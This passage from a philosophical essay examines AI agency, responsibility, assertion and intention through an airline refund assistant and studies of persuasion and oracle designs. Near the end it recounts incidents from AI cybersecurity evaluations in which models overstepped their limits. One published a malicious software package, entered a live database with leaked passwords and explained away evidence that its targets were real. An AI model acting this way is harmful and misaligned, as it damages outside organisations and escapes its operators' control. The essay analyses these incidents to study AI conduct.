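The theory also has a problem. If agency is whatever people assign, a company that convinces everyone that its model is an agent has made it one, and its claim is hard to call false. Timaite and Castelle can reply that only some people are entitled to grant agency, so a regulator's licence counts but advertising does not. However, a regulator needs grounds for granting a licence, and these would presumably include what the system can do, which is the kind of individual property that Timaite and Castelle wanted to move away from.

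### The responsibility gap

If only people can be responsible, some of the harm machines cause may be nobody's responsibility. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know enough about it and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who has proper instructions can take over responsibility for using it. When a machine keeps learning, the maker and the operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

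Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes make unexpected choices. The commanding officer did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

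The Volkswagen fraud leaves no gap of this kind, because the engineers wanted the software to do what it did. The $400 refund is more like the case of Amazon's recruitment program, because nobody wanted it. For systems of that sort, Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility: the system itself, its users, the managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. Many of these people have an excuse. The users may have had no choice about using the system, the managers did not make the individual decisions, and the engineers could not foresee what it would learn.

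Johnson and Verdicchio would look at the manager's earlier decision to do without a confirmation step. The manager could not have predicted this particular refund, but could easily have predicted that the assistant would sometimes misread a message. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites strangers is responsible for the next bite even without knowing whom the dog will bite. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, there will be someone to hold responsible in many of the cases that worry Matthias.

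This works less well when everyone has been careful, because an investigator may trace a mistake all the way back without finding any negligence. The investigator might also blame the wrong person. In deployment B, that could be the clerk, who is the obvious choice because she approved the draft. If her manager expected her to approve four hundred drafts in an afternoon, she had little chance of catching the mistake, and the manager seems more responsible.

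Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. People who think that only humans can be responsible cannot accept this if it means holding the machine itself responsible in some way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would be bad.

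Königs's challenge is more useful to the human-only view. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault. If a car's brakes fail although the manufacturer and the owner did everything they reasonably could, the crash is an accident, and few people would say it reveals a gap in responsibility. If the refund assistant is only a cause, as the brakes are, a freak error is an accident too. The gap seems alarming partly because we imagine the machine making a choice and then look for someone to blame for it.

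But brakes never replaced anyone whose job was to make decisions. In deployment B, a clerk who carelessly approved the refund would have been answerable for it. In deployment C, the airline has given her decision to a system that, on this view, cannot be answerable for anything. So even if this refund was nobody's fault, the manager should be able to explain why removing the clerk was worth the risk to customers.

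## Does talking to people count as acting on the world?

In deployment B, a clerk stands between the assistant and the payment, while in deployment A only the customer does. Suppose the assistant in A tells her that she can rebook within a week at her old fare if she cancels today. The airline has no such rule. She cancels on its website, gets her $400 back and then finds that the seat costs $650.

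She pressed the button herself, so her $250 loss is a mediated effect. But the assistant seems to have done something before that, because it told her something false. If telling people things is a way of acting, the assistant acts in A as well as in C, and every system that interacts also acts.

### Doing things with words

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that speaking is a way of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes three of the acts he distinguished, which a speaker can perform with a single sentence:

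- The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning, such as the sentence about rebooking.
- The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, warning, promising or ordering. Here it would be telling the customer about a rule.
- The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about in the hearer as a result. Here it would be getting her to cancel.

The perlocutionary act depends entirely on how the hearer reacts, much as a mediated effect does. For the illocutionary act, Austin required only that the hearer understand what the speaker is doing, not that she believe the speaker or act on what was said. So if the assistant told the customer about a rule, that act was complete before she decided how to respond.

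*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's levels to a language model that states the time of a meeting without access to a calendar. It argues that the model does assert something, and so presents itself as being in a position to know. On this account, the assistant in A asserted the rebooking rule.

Promises change things more visibly, because they create obligations. Suppose the assistant's message obliges the airline to sell the customer her seat at the old fare. The obligation begins when she reads the message, with no human decision in between, so it is a direct effect by the definition used so far. It depends on people holding businesses to their word, just as the refund in C depends on a payment system that people built. A chatbot whose words can bind a company therefore does more than interact, even if it has no tools.

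Chatbots also make promises they have no way to keep. The assistant in A might say "I'll remind you before the refund deadline", but it will not run again until the customer writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder to pay the rent. With no tools and no information about what they could do later, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of their responses. A leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. Even when they had a suitable tool, all the models sometimes promised to do something without calling the tool to arrange it.

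### Who makes the assertion?

Many philosophers hold that to assert something is to commit yourself to its truth. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted it. Liars do make assertions, even though they don't believe them, because other people can hold them to what they said, just as they can with honest speakers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that we expect speakers to defend their assertions, give reasons for them and withdraw them if they turn out to be unsupported. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that a speaker owes this to the particular person addressed. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sundays and it is closed, I owe an apology to you, but not to everyone in the street.

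It is controversial whether a chatbot can take on a commitment like this, or even say anything meaningful. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack these intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots probably have no intention to communicate, but holds that their output is meaningful anyway. The second view fits deployment A better, since anyone who read the message about rebooking would agree on what it meant, though the customer would have lost her $250 on either view.

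In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction the speaker. They think training a model to be correct may give its output this function, but the model still can't be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctioning works only if hearers keep track of how credible a speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Customers can learn to distrust the assistant in A, and retraining it on their complaints might make it sensitive to their distrust. But it has no interests, so losing their trust is not bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn compare such systems to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. On this view,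 the assistant displayed a false rule without asserting it.

A clerk on her last day at work may have nothing to lose by telling a customer the wrong rule, but she still asserts it. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she, unlike the assistant, is the kind of being who could lose something. Their argument, like Barandiaran and Almendros's, then depends on whether anything can be at stake for a machine.

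Williams and Bayne think there is evidence both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots exist largely because their output is informative. They seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and people don't mind false sentences in a story they asked a chatbot to write. Chatbots also defend and correct what they have said. But they may lack the understanding, beliefs, intentions and grasp of other minds that assertion seems to require.

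Williams and Bayne point out that these abilities come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but is on the way to being able to. They call this "proto-assertion" and argue that chatbots do it too. Some of their evidence comes from two Llama models, in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting this activity, the researchers could make the models treat false statements as true.

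*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models can't perform speech acts because speech acts require understanding other minds. The paper treats this as a kind of causal understanding, and claims that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that some models can work out why an unfamiliar program crashes.

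Proto-assertion describes the assistant in A fairly well. It explains why the customer can sensibly ask "Are you sure?" and may get a correction. But it does not establish who is answerable to her, because a speaker can proto-assert without being answerable for mistakes, as a toddler does when saying "zoo!" after a day at the park.

On a proxy account, she has someone to complain to. The philosopher Philip Nickel imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter says the words in the shop, but her father is the one making the request. Likewise, the airline would be the speaker in A and the assistant its proxy. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court has rejected the defence that a company's chatbot is a third party.

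Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no obvious person or company behind a given statement. This objection applies less to the airline, which put the assistant on its website to answer questions about its own rules. They also take up Butlin and Viebahn's dilemma that a proxy either reads out a script, and so only passes on someone else's assertion, or chooses its own words, and so makes assertions about what the person it speaks for thinks, which requires the very abilities in dispute. Nobody at the airline wrote the rebooking rule, so the assistant was not reading a script. Perhaps the airline never asserted the rule but committed itself in advance to whatever the assistant told customers about fares, just as a shop can be bound by a salesperson's mistake.

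Löhr thinks that proxy accounts work for some exchanges but not others. Suppose a future version of Amazon's Alexa learns from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes the owner an apology. If Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six and dinner is still cold, Amazon can reply that the device is working properly and is still learning. The owner seems to have been wronged by a broken promise, but nobody can be held to that promise. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that such machines speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

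The rebooking rule is more like the chocolate, because it concerns what the airline will do. If the assistant commented on the weather at the customer's destination, that would be closer to the oven. Even then, a company that sells a product knowing it will make mistakes has to justify its decision to sell it.

### How far conversation changes beliefs and behaviour

Researchers can measure how a chatbot's words affect people without settling who the speaker is. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later.

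*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments on the political opinions of about 77,000 people in the UK. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a single message the model had written. When researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed UK policies by text with either an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters who chose the topics, spent about eight hours each on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a further experiment, when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters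 who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from the number of claims it can make.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. People may return to their old views on policy sooner than to a conspiracy theory they have given up, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

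Conversation can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk with a model, which tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition. These attempts raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot may therefore be especially good at getting people to do what they were already inclined to, such as cancelling a trip they had begun to regret.

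*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports similar results for shopping. People chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first. When the chatbot argued for them, 55.5% chose one, even though the products were labeled as sponsored and the researchers had told participants that the chatbot would promote some items.

These experiments used conversations designed to influence the participants, and ordinary use may be quite different. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those people's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations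 (a measure of how widely views vary). One openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of these users never encountered it. The researchers estimated that even users who did see it shifted their views by only about 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

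That is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about the airline. The customer in A raised the subject herself, wanted an answer, and had no opinion about the rebooking rule to defend, so the assistant did not have to persuade her. None of these experiments measured how often people rely on routine answers to practical questions, and that rate could be much higher or lower than the rates for political persuasion.

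### AI that only answers questions

Some researchers have hoped to make very powerful AI safe by keeping it in something like deployment A. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that only answers questions an "oracle". Holden Karnofsky had proposed a related idea, "tool AI", in 2012. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a far more capable system could work the same way, presenting plans and leaving people to carry them out.

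The main objection is that answers influence the people who read them. Bostrom worried that an oracle with goals of its own could choose its answers to manipulate its operators. He suggested running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agreed. A tool without such goals could also be dangerous, because a powerful search for a solution might find a harmful plan that nobody had thought to exclude.

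An oracle could even influence people as a side effect of being rewarded for accuracy. Suppose an airline asks one whether a half-empty flight will go ahead, and tells passengers the answer. If the oracle predicts a cancellation, so many passengers may switch to other flights that the airline cancels this one. The prediction comes true because the oracle made it, and a system trained for accuracy could learn to make such predictions more often.

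In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove a reason for an oracle to manipulate people. On randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and a program later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so influencing readers can't increase its reward. An unintended error in an answer would still mislead people whenever they read it.

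The most developed recent version of the idea is "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. The system is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it or trying to imitate or please anyone.

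A Scientist AI asked about the customer's message might estimate a 4% chance that she wanted to cancel. A company could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Such a guardrail could have stopped the $400 refund in deployment C.

But then a program rather than a person would receive the answer, and blocking the refund would be a direct effect. If the estimate were wrong, a customer who needed a refund might not get one. A Scientist AI could therefore lack goals and still be a subject of action in the weaker sense. Its designers could accept this, because they most want to avoid a powerful system with goals of its own.

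The persuasion experiments are also relevant to the Scientist AI proposal, although their models were instructed to persuade and a Scientist AI would not be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A system with no goal of influencing anyone could still mislead people by being wrong, so answer-only designs depend heavily on how accurate the answers are and how well they convey uncertainty.

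### One wrong rule and one wrong refund

A mediated effect can be larger than a direct one because the expected loss depends on how many people an output affects. It is that number multiplied by the share who lose something as a result, multiplied by the average loss among them.

Suppose the assistant in A tells a million customers about the nonexistent rebooking rule. If 5% rely on it and each loses $250, they lose $12.5 million in total (1,000,000 × 0.05 × $250). One wrong refund in C costs one customer $250, so the airline would have to issue 50,000 wrong refunds to do as much damage. These figures are made up, but the comparison does not depend much on the 5%. Even if only one customer in a thousand relied on the rule, the total would be $250,000.

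This compares a mistake the assistant repeats with one it makes once, so it does not show that talking is more dangerous than paying out money. The last row of the table covers the case where the assistant in C acts on the same rule and cancels a million tickets without asking.

| Mistake | Customers affected | Share who lose $250 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund in C | 1 | 100% | $250 |
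| Wrong rule in A, corrected early | 20,000 | 5% | $250,000 |
| Wrong rule in A, never corrected | 1,000,000 | 5% | $12.5 million |
| Wrong rule in C, never corrected | 1,000,000 | 100% | $250 million |

For the same mistake at the same scale, the loss is twenty times smaller when customers make the decision, because some will check the rule and others never wanted to cancel. Leaving the decision to customers also gives the airline time to hear a complaint and correct the answer. But none of this helps much if the airline treats a chatbot as harmless and never checks what it tells people.

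### What the listener's choice changes

The customer in A was free to ignore the assistant. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that we usually stop tracing a harm back to earlier causes once we reach someone's free, deliberate and informed act. If the assistant had described the rule correctly and she had cancelled and then regretted it, the decision would have been hers and she could not reasonably blame the airline.

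In the actual case, she chose freely, but she cancelled because the airline's assistant told her something false and she believed it. Her choice therefore does little to relieve the airline of responsibility. It would relieve the airline of more if she had good reason to doubt the answer, for instance if a notice beside it told her to check the fare rules. But people often rely on answers despite such notices, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An airline that knows this can't expect a notice alone to prevent such mistakes.

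A listener can also use true information to do something wrong. If the assistant correctly explains that bereavement fares require no proof, and a passenger lies about a funeral to get one, the passenger is responsible for the lie. The airline may have been unwise to have such a rule, but it did not deceive anyone.

Responsibility is harder to judge when an assistant tells only part of the truth. Suppose an airline instructs its assistant to discourage refunds, and the assistant tells a customer only about the fees and delays. Everything it says is accurate, and she decides to keep a ticket she can't use. She made the choice, but the airline is responsible for deliberately leaving out facts that might have changed it.

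The airline could foresee the harm without knowing which customers would rely on the false rebooking rule, just as the owner of a dog that bites strangers can foresee a bite without knowing who will be bitten. The 950,000 customers who did not rely on the rule lost nothing, but if telling people something creates a commitment to them, the airline owes them a correction too.

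## Do these systems intend what they bring about?

A false rule about rebooking cost the customer $250 in deployment A, and an unwanted refund cost her the same in deployment C. If a clerk had caused either loss, she would want to know whether the clerk meant to. More depends on the answer with the assistant, because on the standard account of action, the refund counts as the assistant's action only if the assistant intended it under some description.

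Moving money does not by itself make C a better candidate for having intentions than A, which only writes. People often intend things by talking, and many machines move things without intending anything.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the thing will work as designed, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. The intentional stance means treating the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. By taking the intentional stance, any decent chess player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, even though nobody can work out its next move from the currents in its chips.

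Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He called such a system an "intentional system". Dung's low bar for having goals comes from the same idea. The assistant in C qualifies easily. Someone who assumes that it wants to complete a cancellation, and that it believes the customer asked for one, can predict that it will look up the booking, work out the amount, send the payment and try again if the payment fails. The assistant in A also qualifies, since the same method predicts what it will tell her.

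The usual objection is that a description can be useful without being true. A sailor may find it useful to think of a storm as wanting to reach the coast. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table its programmers had filled in beforehand. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as a thoughtful speaker, yet it does not seem to think.

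Dennett has a good answer about the storm, since meteorologists predict storms better without mentioning desires. Anyone who refused to mention the chess program's aims, however, would miss a real pattern in its play. Block's machine is harder for him because its behavior also shows a real pattern, but the way the machine produces it seems wrong. A language model is not a lookup table, since it can answer questions nobody has asked before. Still, the example suggests that predicting a system's behavior successfully does not settle what is going on inside it.

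Even if Dennett is right, not much follows about blame. Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that Dennett thought a moral agent must be an intentional system, but many intentional systems are not moral agents. Spiegel suggests that AI systems might resemble infants and complex animals in this respect. The assistant could then intend the refund and be no more to blame for it than a toddler is for something they do on purpose.

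### Testing whether a system would adapt

A system can also look purposeful by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, and someone could describe it as trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* excludes the rock because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, if those outputs had different effects.

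The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If the mouse heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, the chance is 30%. If an experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start heading left. Someone who watched only the first arrangement could not tell whether the mouse was after the cheese or just liked going right.

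We can do the same to the airline's assistant. Suppose the payment system starts discarding refund instructions, so no refund reaches customers. Would the assistant in C still issue the instructions?

If nobody told the airline's assistant that refunds were not going through, it would keep sending them, but so would a clerk. The definition concerns systems that have a chance to find out. If the airline added a sentence about the problem to the assistant's instructions, a current language model would very probably stop sending refunds and give the customer a phone number instead. A cruder program that refunds a ticket whenever a message contains the word "cancel" would keep sending them.

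That seems to make the assistant an agent and the cruder program not, but the result depends on what we count as the system. On the paper's account, a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent after training, because its policy no longer changes. The program and its training process together are an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. Similarly, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat.

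By this reasoning, the assistant adapts only if we count the airline's monthly retraining as part of the system, because the numbers inside the assistant are otherwise fixed. Yet the assistant also takes in new information from its instructions and changes its behavior within a single conversation, and it would be odd to deny that this is a way of adapting.

### Testing for a particular intention

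Passing that test shows that a system is steering towards something, but not what that something is. To find out what a system intends, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, imagine that the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. This differs from the earlier test, which cuts the link between the action and its outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she wouldn't bother, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

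More exactly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative at least as good for the agent as what it chose:

expected value of the actual choice ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

A further condition removes from the guarantee anything not needed to make this true. Without it, side effects would count as intended whenever someone listed them alongside the real reason. The condition also covers people who act for several reasons. Alice might donate to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, where no single reason would have been enough. She intends all three outcomes, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she starts getting as a result.

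Suppose training gave the refund assistant 10 points whenever a customer who seemed to want a refund got the money, subtracted 1 point for each payment instruction, and counted nothing else. Suppose also that the assistant now chooses whatever scores highest. Issuing the refund scores 9 points, and only replying scores 0.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of issuing the refund | Value of merely replying | Does the assistant intend the outcome? |
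|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9 | 0 | |
| **The customer gets her $400** | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| **The customer is $250 worse off** | 9 | 0 | No |

On these figures, the assistant intends the customer to have her money and does not intend her loss, which is surely right. If the training had instead rewarded the assistant for producing a payment instruction in the correct format, guaranteeing her the $400 would not change its choice, and it would intend the text of the instruction rather than the refund.

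Barandiaran and Almendros argued that nothing makes any one of these purposes the assistant's real one, since nothing is at stake for it. Ward and colleagues' definition is a partial answer, because the two versions of the assistant would behave differently in an experiment, whoever was watching. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that the points are the engineers' and not the assistant's, since the definition does not cover where a goal came from.

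The assistant's picture of the situation also matters. Ward and colleagues take up an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, the assistant may have intended to refund a customer who wanted to cancel without intending to refund one who was only asking.

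The video game CoinRun shows how developers can misjudge what they have trained. The player has to collect a coin, which in the standard version is always at the far right of the level. Researchers trained a program on this version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so the coin alone was not its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin. The airline could have a similar problem. If almost everyone who mentioned cancelling in the training examples wanted to cancel, the assistant may have learned to respond to the word, whether or not the customer wants to cancel. Testing it on a few hundred messages from people who are only asking about cancelling would probably reveal this.

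### A chatbot that passes and a payment program that fails

Ward and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-4, using it only as a chatbot. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Its answer changed once help was certain, which counts as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the first answer to get the user help.

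In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". When asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Under the definition, GPT-4 also intended the user to say "monkey", as a means of getting them to say "banana".

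All of these outcomes depended on what the user did next, so they were mediated effects. The crude refund program, by contrast, has direct effects but no intentions by either test. It would pay out even if the customer had already received her money.

| | Adjusts when the outcome is certain | Carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Only replies to people** | GPT-4 in the banana game | A menu that prints the refund rule |
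| **Has direct effects** | An assistant that checks whether the customer has been paid | A program that refunds at the word "cancel" |

Neither definition mentions whether a person stands between the output and the outcome. The outcome only has to depend on the system's choice. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of programs that recommend videos or articles. Some researchers worried that these programs might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. But developers would normally build that model from the behaviour of past users. If people responded to the content differently, the model would predict different clicks and the program would learn to recommend different things. So on the paper's test, the program may still be trying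 to influence its users, even though it only shows them things.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added to the prompt that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome may accidentally change several other things.

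The researchers also applied the definition somewhat loosely. Strictly, the system has to change its policy, but with GPT-4 they accepted any reply with a different meaning. By that looser standard a thermostat has intentions too, since it leaves the heater off if the room is already warm. GPT-4 differs from the thermostat in the huge range of changes it can take into account. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and values only if the system makes the best choice under every such change, and they say it is unclear how far language models do this.

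Followers of Anscombe will want more than this. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, stress her idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. A man drawing a robot does not need to watch his hand to know what he is drawing. Zhang and Varshney think AI systems can only simulate giving reasons, because giving reasons depends on a shared understanding among conscious beings.

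They assert this more than they argue for it. But Anscombe's condition does capture something the formal tests leave out. If the assistant can explain the refund only by rereading its own log, it knows about the refund much as an auditor would.

### Models that broke into real systems

The problem of what a model knows about its own conduct became urgent in 2026. That September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Each happened during a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

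Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model had read that an employee of the fictional target company would install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and to get one it tried to obtain a phone number, looking for cryptocurrency to pay for it. Eventually it found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently all run by security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked its passwords, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

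Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In the reasoning it produced before each step, Claude did repeatedly write that it was in one. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

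One reason for the change was a comparison between the model during the incident and fresh copies of it. When researchers showed the copies each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its steps. It once noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but talked itself out of this one step later. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

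The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence, a method close to what Ward and colleagues recommend. If the model acted because it took the internet to be fake, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. When the researchers added such signs just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

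The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did affect its behaviour, since it acted differently when it was certain the target was real. But that belief explains much less of its behaviour than the July account suggested. An instruction to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started.

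With Claude Opus 4.7, the same method showed that a different assumption mattered, one about permission. That model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one. Given further evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a message from the operator forbidding it reduced the rate to zero.

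### What the word "reckless" attributes

Anthropic described the models' conduct as reckless and their reasoning as biased, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise. Calling a person reckless implies that they knew they might hurt someone and took the risk without a good enough reason. Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, and its definition doesn't mention knowledge of the risk.

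The word "intend" plainly fits in the thinner sense, and there is some evidence for the fuller sense too. Researchers paused the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, but the question itself may have prompted the thought. The answers show that the model could recognise the risk when asked. It is less clear that it considered the risk when nobody asked.

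The finding about concealment is also limited, because it concerns the models' actions and not their candour. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak signs that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded. This does not amount to concealing its actions, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. But it makes the model's own account of what it believed poor evidence, so Anscombe's condition is hard to apply. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

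Chai and Railton, in a July 2026 update of their paper, observe that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, while the agents work out the steps in between. Anthropic set the goal of finding the secret text, but the model itself chose to upload the package. It would have had no reason to do so if it had already had the text, so it probably intended the upload by Ward and colleagues' definition. The model was not trying to reach the fifteen security firms that installed the package, so those installations were more like a side effect, until the model used one firm's passwords to continue its search.

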